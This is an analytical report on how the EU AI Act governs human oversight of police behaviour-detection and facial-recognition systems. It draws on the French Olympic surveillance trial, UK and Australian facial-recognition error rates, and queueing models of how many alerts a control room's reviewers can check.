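Under Article 26(2), the deployer's main oversight duty is to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Much of this resembles the data protection regulators' test for meaningful human intervention. The Act does not define "support", but the term could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the queue, someone to consult about a difficult match, and enough time to make the comparison.

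Deployers also have to monitor how the system works in practice, and public authorities must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to an explanation. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, although EU or national law can restrict this right.

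The right under Article 86 is of little use to people who do not know that software was involved. In the French tunnel case, the offence report did not mention the software. Someone stopped after a behaviour-detection alert would usually not have this right anyway, because the system behind the alert would not be high-risk.

### Two people for every face match, unless the law says otherwise

The last paragraph of Article 14 applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. It covers both live and retrospective facial recognition. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Approaching someone because of a match is an action, so the check must happen before officers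 approach the person.

The word "separately" suggests that the second person should make their own comparison, not just countersign the first. But recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, accepts that it may be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. Log entries can show that two people entered a confirmation, but not that each made their own comparison. Whether a second reviewer reduces errors is a question for the experimental evidence on safeguards.

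The two-person rule has a large exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A legislature can grant this exemption, but a police force cannot grant it to itself, and the Act does not explain what would make a second check disproportionate. The case for an exemption would be strong if an attack were imminent and only one trained reviewer were on duty, but much weaker for a search of recorded video when police have days to check the results. Under the exemption, a police officer, who can arrest the person, could act after one check, while a stadium's private security staff might need two people to confirm a match. The rest of Article 14 would still apply to the police.

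The meaning of "remote" creates another gap. The European Commission gives the example of a public event in a city square where everyone entering a fenced area must stand in a marked zone and face a camera, which compares them with a terrorism watchlist. Notices tell people about the check in advance. The Commission does not regard this as remote identification because people take part consciously, so the two-person rule would not apply. Yet someone the system wrongly matches faces the same accusation as someone matched by a ceiling camera, and may have had no practical way to attend the event without being scanned.

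### When a match is not enough to act on

The Act largely bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places. Article 5(1)(h) leaves three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, Article 5(3) prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output. Article 26(10) sets the same rule for retrospective identification.

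These rules are narrower than Article 11 of the LED in that they cover only adverse legal effects, not other significant effects. But they are stricter in that they have no exception like the LED's for national laws with safeguards.

The Act does not define "solely" here. Suppose a reviewer compares the watchlist photo with the camera image, agrees with the software and sends officers to make an arrest. A person has intervened, but the only evidence is still the resemblance the software found. The European Commission notes that the rule adds to the human oversight requirement, and suggests that further analysis could examine whether the person was elsewhere or could not be the suspect for another reason. The rule therefore seems to require corroboration, meaning evidence for the suspicion that does not come from the AI system. In the draft's example of a terrorist attack, the software ranks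 possible suspects and investigators need other evidence to establish who the person is. On this reading, comparing the same two images again would not be enough for an arrest. A brief request for identification might be lawful without other evidence, depending on whether it has an adverse legal effect under national law.

Article 26(10) also requires the police to request authorisation when they use the technology retrospectively in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. They must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, either beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use.

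The first identification of a potential suspect needs no such authorisation if it rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The European Commission treats a search as initial identification when police are asking who someone is, as when they compare a face in video of a stabbing with their database. It treats a search as targeted when they are asking where a suspect is, as when they trace a known person's movements through station cameras. This distinction gives little protection to an innocent lookalike, because a wrong name usually enters the investigation during initial identification. Even when authorisation is required, the authorising body assesses whether the search is strictly necessary, not whether a match is correct.

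Some retrospective searches are unlawful regardless of how a reviewer handles the results. For example, the police may not run facial recognition on everyone filmed in a city centre over a weekend just to see whether any offenders appear. They must also submit annual reports to the supervisory authorities and document each use in the police file, so a defence lawyer at least has a record to look for.

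### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. It does not ban systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in criminal activity if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. According to the European Commission, this means a reasonable suspicion must already exist.

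This allowance therefore applies only if the facts come before the software's assessment. If software picks out a traveller as a likely offender from their profile and a reviewer then agrees, the review comes too late to bring the system within the allowance.

Most behaviour-detection alerts fall well outside the ban because they report what someone is doing now. Software that labelled people as likely thieves from the way they walked would be much closer to being banned. The draft warns that border tools that predict "criminal intent" from gaze or speech may also fall under the ban.

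### Awareness of automation bias

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. But they doubt that it will do much good as written. The provider must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, though the text does not expressly require anyone to show that reviewers then make less biased decisions.

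Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will simply put a warning in the manual and consider the duty met. They argue that this would misread Article 14, which requires effective oversight and therefore measures that actually work.

The provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Research reviewed by Laux and Ruschemeier links the bias to screen design, tiredness, training, accountability, workload and the complexity of the task. A software company designs the screen, while the police force decides how many alerts each reviewer handles and how long shifts last. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26(2) together as requiring deployers to address the causes they control. This reading is sensible, but the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, and a court could read it more literally and limit the duty to providers.

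Proving a breach would be difficult. It usually takes a pattern across many decisions to demonstrate automation bias, because even careful reviewers sometimes confirm a wrong face match. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine working conditions and the time stamps on past decisions for signs of inattention. Showing that a reviewer was wrong also requires knowing the correct answer, which is easier to establish for an intrusion than for a "suspicious" movement.

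The cautious drafting can reasonably be defended. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias in work with AI and what reduces it, and a remedy that helps in one control room may fail in another. Pressure to eliminate the bias could also make reviewers too sceptical. People sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human, which could lead a reviewer to dismiss a real intrusion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on over-reliance may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy, even if that means accepting some human errors.

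That argument justifies not prescribing one remedy for everyone, but it is less convincing as a reason not to test whether a remedy works. A provider could show reviewers matches that it knows to be false and count how many they confirm, without first settling why they confirm them. Laux and Ruschemeier describe empirical testing as a possible "gold standard", though they expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

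They also identify a problem with the Article 6(3) exemption. The exemption assumes that some systems have little influence on human decisions, but automation bias can give a system influence that its provider never intended. If the provider claims the exemption, Article 14 and its duty to make reviewers aware of the bias do not apply. The Commission insists on a narrow reading of the exemption, which reduces this problem, but providers still assess their own systems.

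### Does "effective" oversight limit the number of alerts?

The Act sets no maximum number of alerts per reviewer and no minimum time for checking one. It does set numbers elsewhere, such as two people for a face match and 48 hours to request authorisation, so a court is unlikely to add numerical limits here.

Still, the word "effectively" must rule out some systems. If a system sends a single reviewer a new face match every five seconds, all day, that reviewer has no realistic chance to interpret each result, let alone decide whether to disregard it, so the system does not enable them to do what Article 14 lists. Oversight must stop being effective above some volume of alerts, which will depend on how hard the alerts are to judge, how good the screen is and how many people share the work. The Act therefore implies a limit for each installation but gives no figure that applies to all of them.

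It is less clear whether the provider or the police force would be responsible for exceeding this limit. The provider does not decide how many cameras a force connects, but it can state how many alerts its oversight arrangements are designed for. A force that far exceeded that figure would struggle to argue that it had given its reviewers the necessary support. If the provider gave no figure, each could blame the other. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" would give both some room for argument, especially in an emergency.

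This argument applies only to high-risk systems. Someone who objects to the volume of alerts from an ordinary intrusion detector would have to rely on data protection law or national rules instead.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

Technical standards could eventually supply some of the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). For now, following the draft standards on human oversight gives providers no presumption of compliance, and police forces have no settled review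 time or staffing ratio from them. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies, so that providers must keep up as the evidence changes.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the application of Articles 14 and 26 to new police systems until 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were delayed. The bans on individual crime prediction and live police biometrics took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

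Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules generally apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. For systems intended for public authorities, however, the Act as adopted in 2024 required providers and deployers to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The 2026 amendment moved several related dates, so a police force should check the current text before relying on the 2030 deadline. If that deadline stands, a force that installs a retrospective facial recognition system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 or Article 26(10) applied.

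## How detection systems produce alerts and why most can be false

The AI Act sets no maximum number of alerts, so how many a reviewer receives depends on the software, its settings and what happens in front of the cameras. Most of those alerts can be false even if the software classifies almost every scene correctly. Real incidents are rare, and the software checks so many harmless scenes that a very small error rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

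### From video to alert

Behaviour detection usually works in four steps. The software first finds people and objects in each video frame, using a neural network trained on labelled pictures. It then links these finds from frame to frame so that it can follow each person or object while it stays in view. Some systems also reduce each person to a skeleton, a stick figure with points for the joints, which shows how someone stands and moves but leaves out their face and clothes.

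Next, the software assesses what is happening. For some events, a developer can write a rule. For example, an intrusion is a person inside a zone that staff have drawn on the picture, and an abandoned bag is a bag with nobody beside it for, say, a minute. Rules for fights and falls are much harder to write, so developers train the software on short clips labelled to show which ones contain the event. The software learns to score new scenes by how closely they resemble those examples. This takes a very large number of clips, according to the Comité d'évaluation.

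Finally, the software compares its result with a threshold and sends an alert if the result is high enough. The threshold may be a number of people or seconds if the software uses a rule, but for a learned score it is a point on a scale. Staff can usually find a good threshold for a learned score only by trial and error.

Every step can produce errors, and most kinds occurred in the French trial. The software mistook benches, signs, cleaning machines and puddles for abandoned bags. It sometimes made the same mistake with people who were sitting still, notably homeless people. It could not tell a bag's owner from a stranger who stopped beside it, so a bag left in a busy station could go unreported. Zones caused errors because a camera's picture is flat, so a passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the tracks. In Cannes, the weapon detector reacted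 to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, and another detector mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

Staff had calibrated cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics made detection so unreliable that they had to switch some off for a while. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic water sports site east of Paris, branches in the wind, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts.

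The minimum interval between alerts also affects how many reach the queue, without changing the software's accuracy. The RATP's supplier set it at 30 seconds for alerts of the same type from the same zone, so a cleaner's bucket could produce up to 120 alerts an hour. A longer interval would reduce the repetition, but a second, real incident might then go unreported.

### A control room with 2.6 million checks a day

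An invented example shows how false alerts can outnumber true ones. A control room has 300 cameras, and its software checks each of them in 10-second windows. That makes 8,640 checks per camera per day, or 2,592,000 in total. On one day there are 20 real incidents, each in a separate window. The software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it correctly ignores 999 of every 1,000 harmless windows.

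The software finds 18 of the 20 incidents. It also sends an alert for 0.1% of the 2,591,980 harmless windows, which is about 2,592 false alerts. The reviewers therefore receive about 2,610 alerts, of which 18 are true, so the precision is 0.7%, or one true alert in 145.

The same reasoning applies to any system. Let *N* be the number of windows, *p* the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate.

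- Real events number *p·N*, so there are *s·p·N* true alerts.
- Harmless windows number *(1−p)·N*, so there are *f·(1−p)·N* false alerts.

Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

**precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))**

Because *N* cancels, connecting more cameras of the same kind doesn't change precision, but it does give reviewers more alerts. Better sensitivity hardly helps. If the software in the example caught all 20 incidents, precision would rise only from 0.69% to 0.77%. The false positive rate matters far more when events are this rare. For half the alerts to be true, the software would have to raise a false alert in no more than about one of every 144,000 harmless windows.

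The table shows what raising the threshold does in the same control room, with invented error rates for four settings.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed incidents | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.5% | 19 | 12,960 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 2,592 | 2 | 0.7% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 12 | 259 | 8 | 4% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.001% | 6 | 26 | 14 | 19% |

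Even at the highest threshold, four out of five alerts are false, and the software misses most of the incidents. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better software would reduce both.

The example is simpler than a real control room. A reflection that triggers one false alert will probably trigger more, so false alerts tend to come in bursts from a few cameras. An incident can also last longer than one window. But the assumption that incidents are rare is realistic. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around an abandoned object about 14,000 times a year. If each object appeared on one of the roughly 20,000 cameras in its stations, the average camera would show one about every 500 days.

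### Who tested what in France

The French trial used real cameras and software that the Interior Ministry bought from private companies. France's national testing laboratory first tested five products on video the ministry had prepared. The ministry based 60% of the score on technical quality and 40% on price. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for public transport, and Videtics supplied Cannes. A third company won a contract but nobody used its software, so most of the results concern Wintics. The state had committed about €886,000 by early January 2025.

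Every product had to detect intrusions, crowd movements and abnormal crowding. Abandoned objects, weapons, fires and people on the ground were optional. The ministry ruled out software that keeps learning while in use, so dismissing alerts about the same bench fifty times did not improve the software's detection. Results improved during the trial mainly because staff learned to place cameras, draw zones and set thresholds better.

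The operators staffed alert review differently. SNCF authorised eleven volunteers, eight of whom reviewed alerts in three overlapping shifts from 6.30 am to 2 am. It brought in no extra reviewers for the software because early tests had produced few alerts. The RATP trained about thirty people. The Paris police had fewer than ten trained video operators during the Olympics and added about twenty for the Paralympics. They ran the software only from three hours before the sporting events until two hours afterwards. Cannes authorised nine officers to provide cover 24 hours a day during its film festival. The Paris police pointed out that it was difficult to assign someone solely to watch for alerts in busy periods, which is also when operators most want the software.

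Training was short. RATP staff had about an hour on the software, plus a session on data protection. Paris police operators had a two-hour module on the settings and the event log but no specific training in civil liberties, which the force considered part of every officer's basic education. SNCF gave three two-hour modules, including one on ethics that the rules did not require. In Cannes, Videtics held a day's training for each event. The Comité d'évaluation found the software easy to learn, and an hour may well be enough to learn to operate it, but it is a short time to learn when to doubt its alerts.

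### How many French alerts were correct

The operators' own counts of correct alerts vary greatly with the type of event. An alert is correct here if the picture contained what the software had been set to find.

| Operator and period | Type of alert | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowding | 346 | 305 | 88% |
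| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowding | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Movement in the wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | 100% |

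The Paris police kept no such figures for the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. The perfect scores in the table are based on very few alerts.

Intrusion and crowding alerts were mostly correct, while most abandoned-object alerts were false at both transport operators. Abandoned bags are harder to detect because the software has to recognise a bag, determine that it is unattended and ignore the other objects in a station, whereas intrusion software has to find a person in a place where people seldom go. Of SNCF's 168 false object alerts during the Olympics, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from reflections, puddles and light.

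SNCF's results had been much worse before the Games. In 23 days of preparation, 437 of 662 alerts (66%) were false. SNCF then counted 1,552 alerts over 56 days of live use, about 28 a day. It stated that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but this does not fit its other figures. If the six events in the table include the Olympics, as they seem to, at least 54 of the Olympic intrusion alerts must have been false. Together with the 168 false object alerts, that means at most 78% of the Olympic alerts were correct.

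In Cannes, the software sent 37,194 alerts during the film festival, although the town never used it on more than 17 cameras at once during the trial. Officers handled 25,639 of them and left almost a third unhandled. None of the alerts they handled required anyone to go to the scene. Staff had only four days to calibrate the system, and only the detectors for zone crossings and direction of travel worked properly in the crowds.

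For later events, Cannes used lower, fixed cameras and raised the alert thresholds. Staff described the fall in false alerts as decisive. The weapon detector now detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed at the festival, but it also flagged toy pistols, pushchairs and bag straps. At a marathon, the detector for movement in the wrong direction flagged movement in the right direction instead, and Videtics did not fix it in time for the race.

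### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The table above counts an alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks as correct, although it wastes the reviewer's time. The Comité d'évaluation calls such an alert an operational false positive. A technical false positive is an error by the software, such as a puddle reported as a bag.

In SNCF's Olympic figures for abandoned objects, 168 of the software's 270 alerts were technical errors. Another 81 were for cleaning equipment that really had been left unattended. Only 21 alerts (8%) were relevant, although 38% were technically correct.

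The gap was even wider at the RATP, where three-quarters of the Olympic alerts were correct but reviewers referred only 0.7%. The invented control room's precision was also 0.7%, but that was because its software made thousands of mistakes, while the RATP's software mostly reported things that were really there. A reviewer using either system would have dismissed well over a hundred alerts for each one worth passing on.

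The two kinds of false positive need different remedies. A better product or a better camera position reduces technical errors. To avoid alerts about maintenance workers, an operator can redraw the zones or limit when the software sends alerts, for instance by turning it off at night if no patrol is available to respond.

It isn't always clear which alerts should count as correct. A suitcase whose owner is just out of the picture is not abandoned, but the Comité d'évaluation thought one could reasonably call the alert correct, since a person would then check. SNCF treated an object as potentially relevant if its contents were hidden or it was dangerous in itself, like a gas cylinder, and treated a broom as irrelevant. Each operator used its own criteria, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

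### The events nobody counted

The French operators seldom checked what the software had missed, although the Comité d'évaluation asked several times for checks on a sample of video. The operators cited a lack of time and resources.

SNCF reviewed the incident reports its command post had received and found none that the software should have covered, given the incident's type, time and camera. It also looked into a crowding problem at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras set to detect crowding could have captured it. The software had therefore missed nothing in the video it analysed, but the control room received no alert about a real problem.

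The Paris police did no checks of their own. At Vaires-sur-Marne the software detected two police patrols entering a restricted zone, and when the Comité d'évaluation asked, the force confirmed that no other patrols had gone there that day. That the software detected both patrols is encouraging but proves very little. The Comité d'évaluation would have liked staff to act out incidents, such as leaving a bag or walking into a closed area. It is a pity that this was not done, as it would have been cheap.

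Without such tests, a high share of correct alerts can be misleading. An operator can nearly always increase that share by raising the system's thresholds, but the system may then miss more real cases, and nobody will notice unless someone measures the misses.

### Few interventions, and an extension

Interventions were almost as rare as arrests. SNCF recorded three during the Olympics, one during the Paralympics and three in earlier tests. The Comité d'évaluation counted one for the Paris police, over an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. The force listed 55 Paralympic detections as useful to its command room, so the number of results depends on whether moving officers or taking a closer look counts as one.

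The Games were also an unusual setting for testing the software, because so many officers, guards and volunteers were present. One test camera covered a side entrance where police were already checking everyone. The software was more useful where there were few people, as on the large uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne. The RATP found that the software halved the time from alert to intervention. The Comité d'évaluation judged the operational benefit limited but real, which seems fair for intrusions but too favourable for fires and abandoned objects.

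Parliament took up an extension without waiting for stronger evidence. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) sought to delete the extension, which it described as two more years, from the 2030 Winter Games bill, but the amendment failed. According to the Sénat record, negotiators from the two chambers agreed on the extension and strengthened the ethical support for staff who take part. A separate security law, RIPOST, also contains measures on algorithmic video surveillance. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of that law in the summer of 2026.

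### Punches and kicks in Mannheim and Hamburg

Police in two German cities have tried using software to detect violence, which is harder than detecting intrusions. Mannheim's police have been working since 2018 with Fraunhofer IOSB, a public research institute, on software that looks for movements typical of violence, such as punches and kicks. Hamburg's police tested the institute's software in 2023 on Hansaplatz, a square near the main railway station. The software reduces the image of each person to a skeleton and alerts an officer when the person's movements resemble an attack. The officer then looks at the video and decides whether to send a patrol.

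Neither force appears to have published counts of true and false alerts comparable to the French ones, and the French intrusion figures may not apply to fight detection. Two friends hugging can look much like two people fighting when the software reduces them to skeletons, and hugs are much more common than fights in a city square. Both facts lower the share of alerts that are correct. A usable evaluation would need the number of alerts per camera per day, the share that showed real violence, and the number of fights the software missed.

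### Few false alerts among millions of faces

Police forces that use live facial recognition report very different numbers. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and had ten false alerts, according to its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten people. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 2,077 alerts in the same period, of which 2,067 were true. A later release from the force, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year.

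Western Australia's police tried live facial recognition in 100 deployments at 43 locations from 22 June to 31 October 2026. The force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that they scanned 1,380,882 faces and received 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports that Essex Police made 383,356 attempts to match a face and received 61 alerts, one of them incorrect.

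The British Transport Police did far worse with an equally low number of false alerts. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that by June 2026 the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and received only one alert, which was false.

| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
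|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The last two columns divide the same false alerts by different totals. The rate per face divides them by everyone who passed the camera, nearly all of whom were never likely to trigger an alert, and shows how small a passer-by's risk of a false alert is. The rate per alert divides them by the number of matches the system reported. It is more useful for human review because an officer looking at a match needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Western Australia's police give only the rate per face, 0.00065%, but an officer there would have found about one alert in 32 to be false.

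The British Transport Police figures show why the rate of false alerts per face scanned can't stand in for the share of alerts that are false. The rate per face was about the same as in London's streets, yet every alert was wrong, because the system had not found a single person on the watchlist. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. We can't tell from the alert counts alone whether hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were running or the system missed them.

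### Why face matches do better in the formula

The precision formula explains most of the difference between these results and the invented control room. Only one window in 130,000 contained an incident in the invented room, while the Metropolitan Police's system in London correctly picked out about one face in 1,450. The watchlist includes suspects, people wanted by the courts and people under court-imposed conditions, who are evidently not so rare where the police put the cameras.

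The false positive rate differs even more. The Metropolitan Police's rate was about 0.0003%, roughly 300 times lower than the 0.1% in the invented example. At the police's rate, the invented control room would have had about eight false alerts a day alongside its 18 true ones, a precision of about 70%. A system can therefore avoid low precision when events are rare, but only if its false positive rate is extremely low.

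Face matching can reach such a rate more easily than detection of suspicious movements can. The system is looking for particular people, whose features differ in many small ways, and the police choose where the camera stands. A "fight" is also harder to define exactly than a face in a photograph. False alerts also increase with the length of the watchlist, because a list of 1,000 people gives each passer-by 1,000 chances of resembling somebody on it. A force that makes its list ten times longer should expect roughly ten times as many false alerts unless it raises the threshold.

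POST says some police systems score similarity from 0 to 1 and ignore any score below 0.6. With a higher threshold, more wanted people would walk past undetected. Outside a test, these misses are hard to count because the police don't know which wanted people walked past.

Precision can also change over time. According to deployment records cited by the South East Londoner, a local news site, the share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. A reviewer can therefore have much more reason to trust a match from a recent live facial recognition system than from an early one.

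An average can also hide who the false alerts affect. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts concerned Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few either to measure a difference precisely or to rule one out.

A true face match, like a correct intrusion alert, may not lead to action. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from 2,067 true alerts, and its watchlist included people officers only wanted to check for breaches of court conditions. In Western Australia, 283 correct alerts led to 122 arrests and 146 identifications of registered sex offenders. Still, a far higher share of alerts gave officers something to act on than at the RATP.

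These low error rates do not apply to retrospective searches. As POST explains, British police compare a suspect's image with a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records, and the software lists the most similar ones for an operator to verify. If a search returns ten different people, at least nine of them are wrong, however good the software is. If the suspect is not in the database, all ten are wrong, though the person at the top of the list may look very much like the suspect.

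## How many alerts a control room can review

Reviewers in the invented control room with 300 cameras receive 2,610 alerts a day, 18 of them true. Two people working without a break could check them all if each alert took a minute. But an alert would wait almost five minutes on average for review, and one bad hour could leave a backlog that lasts most of a day. Review capacity, the number of alerts the available reviewers can check properly in a given time, therefore has to be well above the average number that arrive in that time.

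### Two reviewers and 109 alerts an hour

Alerts wait in a single queue for the next free reviewer. The length of the queue depends on how often alerts arrive, how long each check takes and how many reviewers are working. These three factors also determine the share of time reviewers are busy.

At 2,610 alerts a day, about 109 arrive each hour. If the average check takes a minute, that is 109 minutes of work for two reviewers with 120 minutes between them, so they are busy 91% of the time.

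If an alert came exactly every 33 seconds and each check took exactly a minute, no alert would wait. But real alerts come irregularly, perhaps five in one minute and then none for the next three. Reviewers can't use the quiet minutes to check alerts that haven't arrived, so they can only clear a backlog with spare capacity. They have room for about 11 more alerts an hour, so a run of a dozen extra alerts takes about an hour to clear.

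Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait. For two reviewers who share one queue, let *t* be the average time per check and *u* the share of time they are busy:

**mean wait = t·u² / (1−u²)**

As *u* approaches 100%, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula to two reviewers and one-minute checks.

| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
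|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 1.8 minutes |
| 109 | 91% | 4.6 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.3 minutes |
| 118.8 | 99% | 49 minutes |

In the invented control room, eight alerts are waiting at a typical moment, and about 13% of alerts wait more than ten minutes. A third reviewer would cut the mean wait from 4.6 minutes to about 18 seconds. Each reviewer would be busy only 60% of the time, and this spare time keeps the wait short, though it may look wasteful in a budget.

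Small changes in the other direction greatly lengthen the wait. If the average check took 63 seconds instead of 60, the average alert would wait ten minutes for one of the two reviewers. The wait would also be about ten minutes if checks still took 60 seconds but each reviewer watched half the cameras and had a separate queue, because one could sit idle while the other fell behind.

These results assume that alerts arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. They also assume that check times vary widely, with many short checks and a few long ones. If every check took exactly a minute, the wait would be about half as long. The reviewers in the model handle alerts in order, without breaks or other work. A real control room with these averages would probably do worse, because reviewers take breaks and answer the radio, and false alerts tend to come in clusters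 from the same few cameras.

### One bad hour

Suppose it starts to rain and alerts triple for an hour, to 326. To keep up, the two reviewers would have to spend no more than 22 seconds on each. If they keep spending a minute on each, they check 120 and have 206 left at the end of the hour. The last of these waits about an hour and three-quarters. When alerts return to normal, the reviewers can check only 11 more an hour than arrive, so the backlog lasts another 18 hours. With three reviewers, it would last about two hours.

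The daily figures would hardly show this, because the extra alerts raise the day's total by 8% and the hourly average stays below the two reviewers' capacity of 120. Ordinary variation over the day can cause the same problem. If three-quarters of the 2,610 alerts came in the busier half of the day, 163 would arrive each hour, and the reviewers would be more than 500 alerts behind after those twelve hours.

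At a minute per check, the 120 alerts an hour that the RATP's bucket triggered on a single camera would take up all of both reviewers' time. In practice, they would recognise the bucket and dismiss each repeat in a second or two, but the alerts would still interrupt them 120 times an hour.

Bursts may also coincide with real danger. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network for intrusions. The sailor is busiest when the submarine is near the surface in crowded waters, which is when a real intrusion would do the most harm. They propose estimating the sailor's workload from the vessel's own data and holding back low-value alerts when it is high. They have not yet tested whether such data predict how well people review alerts. Still, their objection to treating a reviewer's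 capacity as constant applies to a station control room on the night of a football match, when staff are also directing patrols and answering calls.

### What gives way under overload

When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can check them, who is harmed depends on what happens next. Reviewers can check each alert more quickly or let a backlog build up. Alerts can expire, either because the software removes them or because the incident is over. Reviewers can also start to dismiss or accept alerts by default, without really looking at them.

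| Response to overload | Person flagged by a false alert | Victim of a real incident |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter checks | More likely to meet a patrol | More likely that a reviewer dismisses the alert |
| Backlog | Officers may act on an outdated picture | Help comes late |
| Alerts expire unseen | No direct harm | No help, unless someone else raises the alarm |
| Dismissal by default | No direct harm | No help, unless someone else raises the alarm |
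| Acceptance by default | Officers may stop them without a real check | Patrols may be busy with false alerts |

Shortening checks does less harm for alerts that need only a glance than for face matches. Reviewers may also become less accurate as they tire, though this has more to do with human judgement than with queues.

Most of the harm in the table falls on victims. If nobody opens the alerts, people whom the software wrongly flags are safe, but the system protects nobody. The main danger to those people is that reviewers accept alerts by default. Default acceptance also matters most under data protection law's prohibitions on solely automated decisions, because a dismissed alert rarely has a serious effect on anyone. A force with an overloaded control room could therefore fail to protect the public without breaching either prohibition.

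The experience of computer security teams suggests that dismissal is common. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, which found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. Vectra sells detection products, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But Conklin and colleagues also cite research on hospitals, where between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid and staff responded more slowly to real ones. Conklin and colleagues attribute both ignoring the screen and rubber-stamping its output to the same overload.

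Whether reviewers accept or dismiss alerts by default probably depends on how a mistake would affect them. Reviewers who fear an inquiry are more likely to accept alerts, while those with only one patrol to send are more likely to dismiss them. Cannes left almost a third of its film festival alerts unhandled, but it may have missed little, since none of the alerts it did handle had required anyone to go to the scene.

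### Child abuse reports sent to police

The longest-running example of police receiving more automated reports than they have time to investigate is the CyberTipline, a US system for reporting online child sexual abuse material. US law requires online platforms to report the material they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. As Lawfare explains, most US reports go to one of dozens of regional task forces, which can close a report, investigate it or send it to local police.

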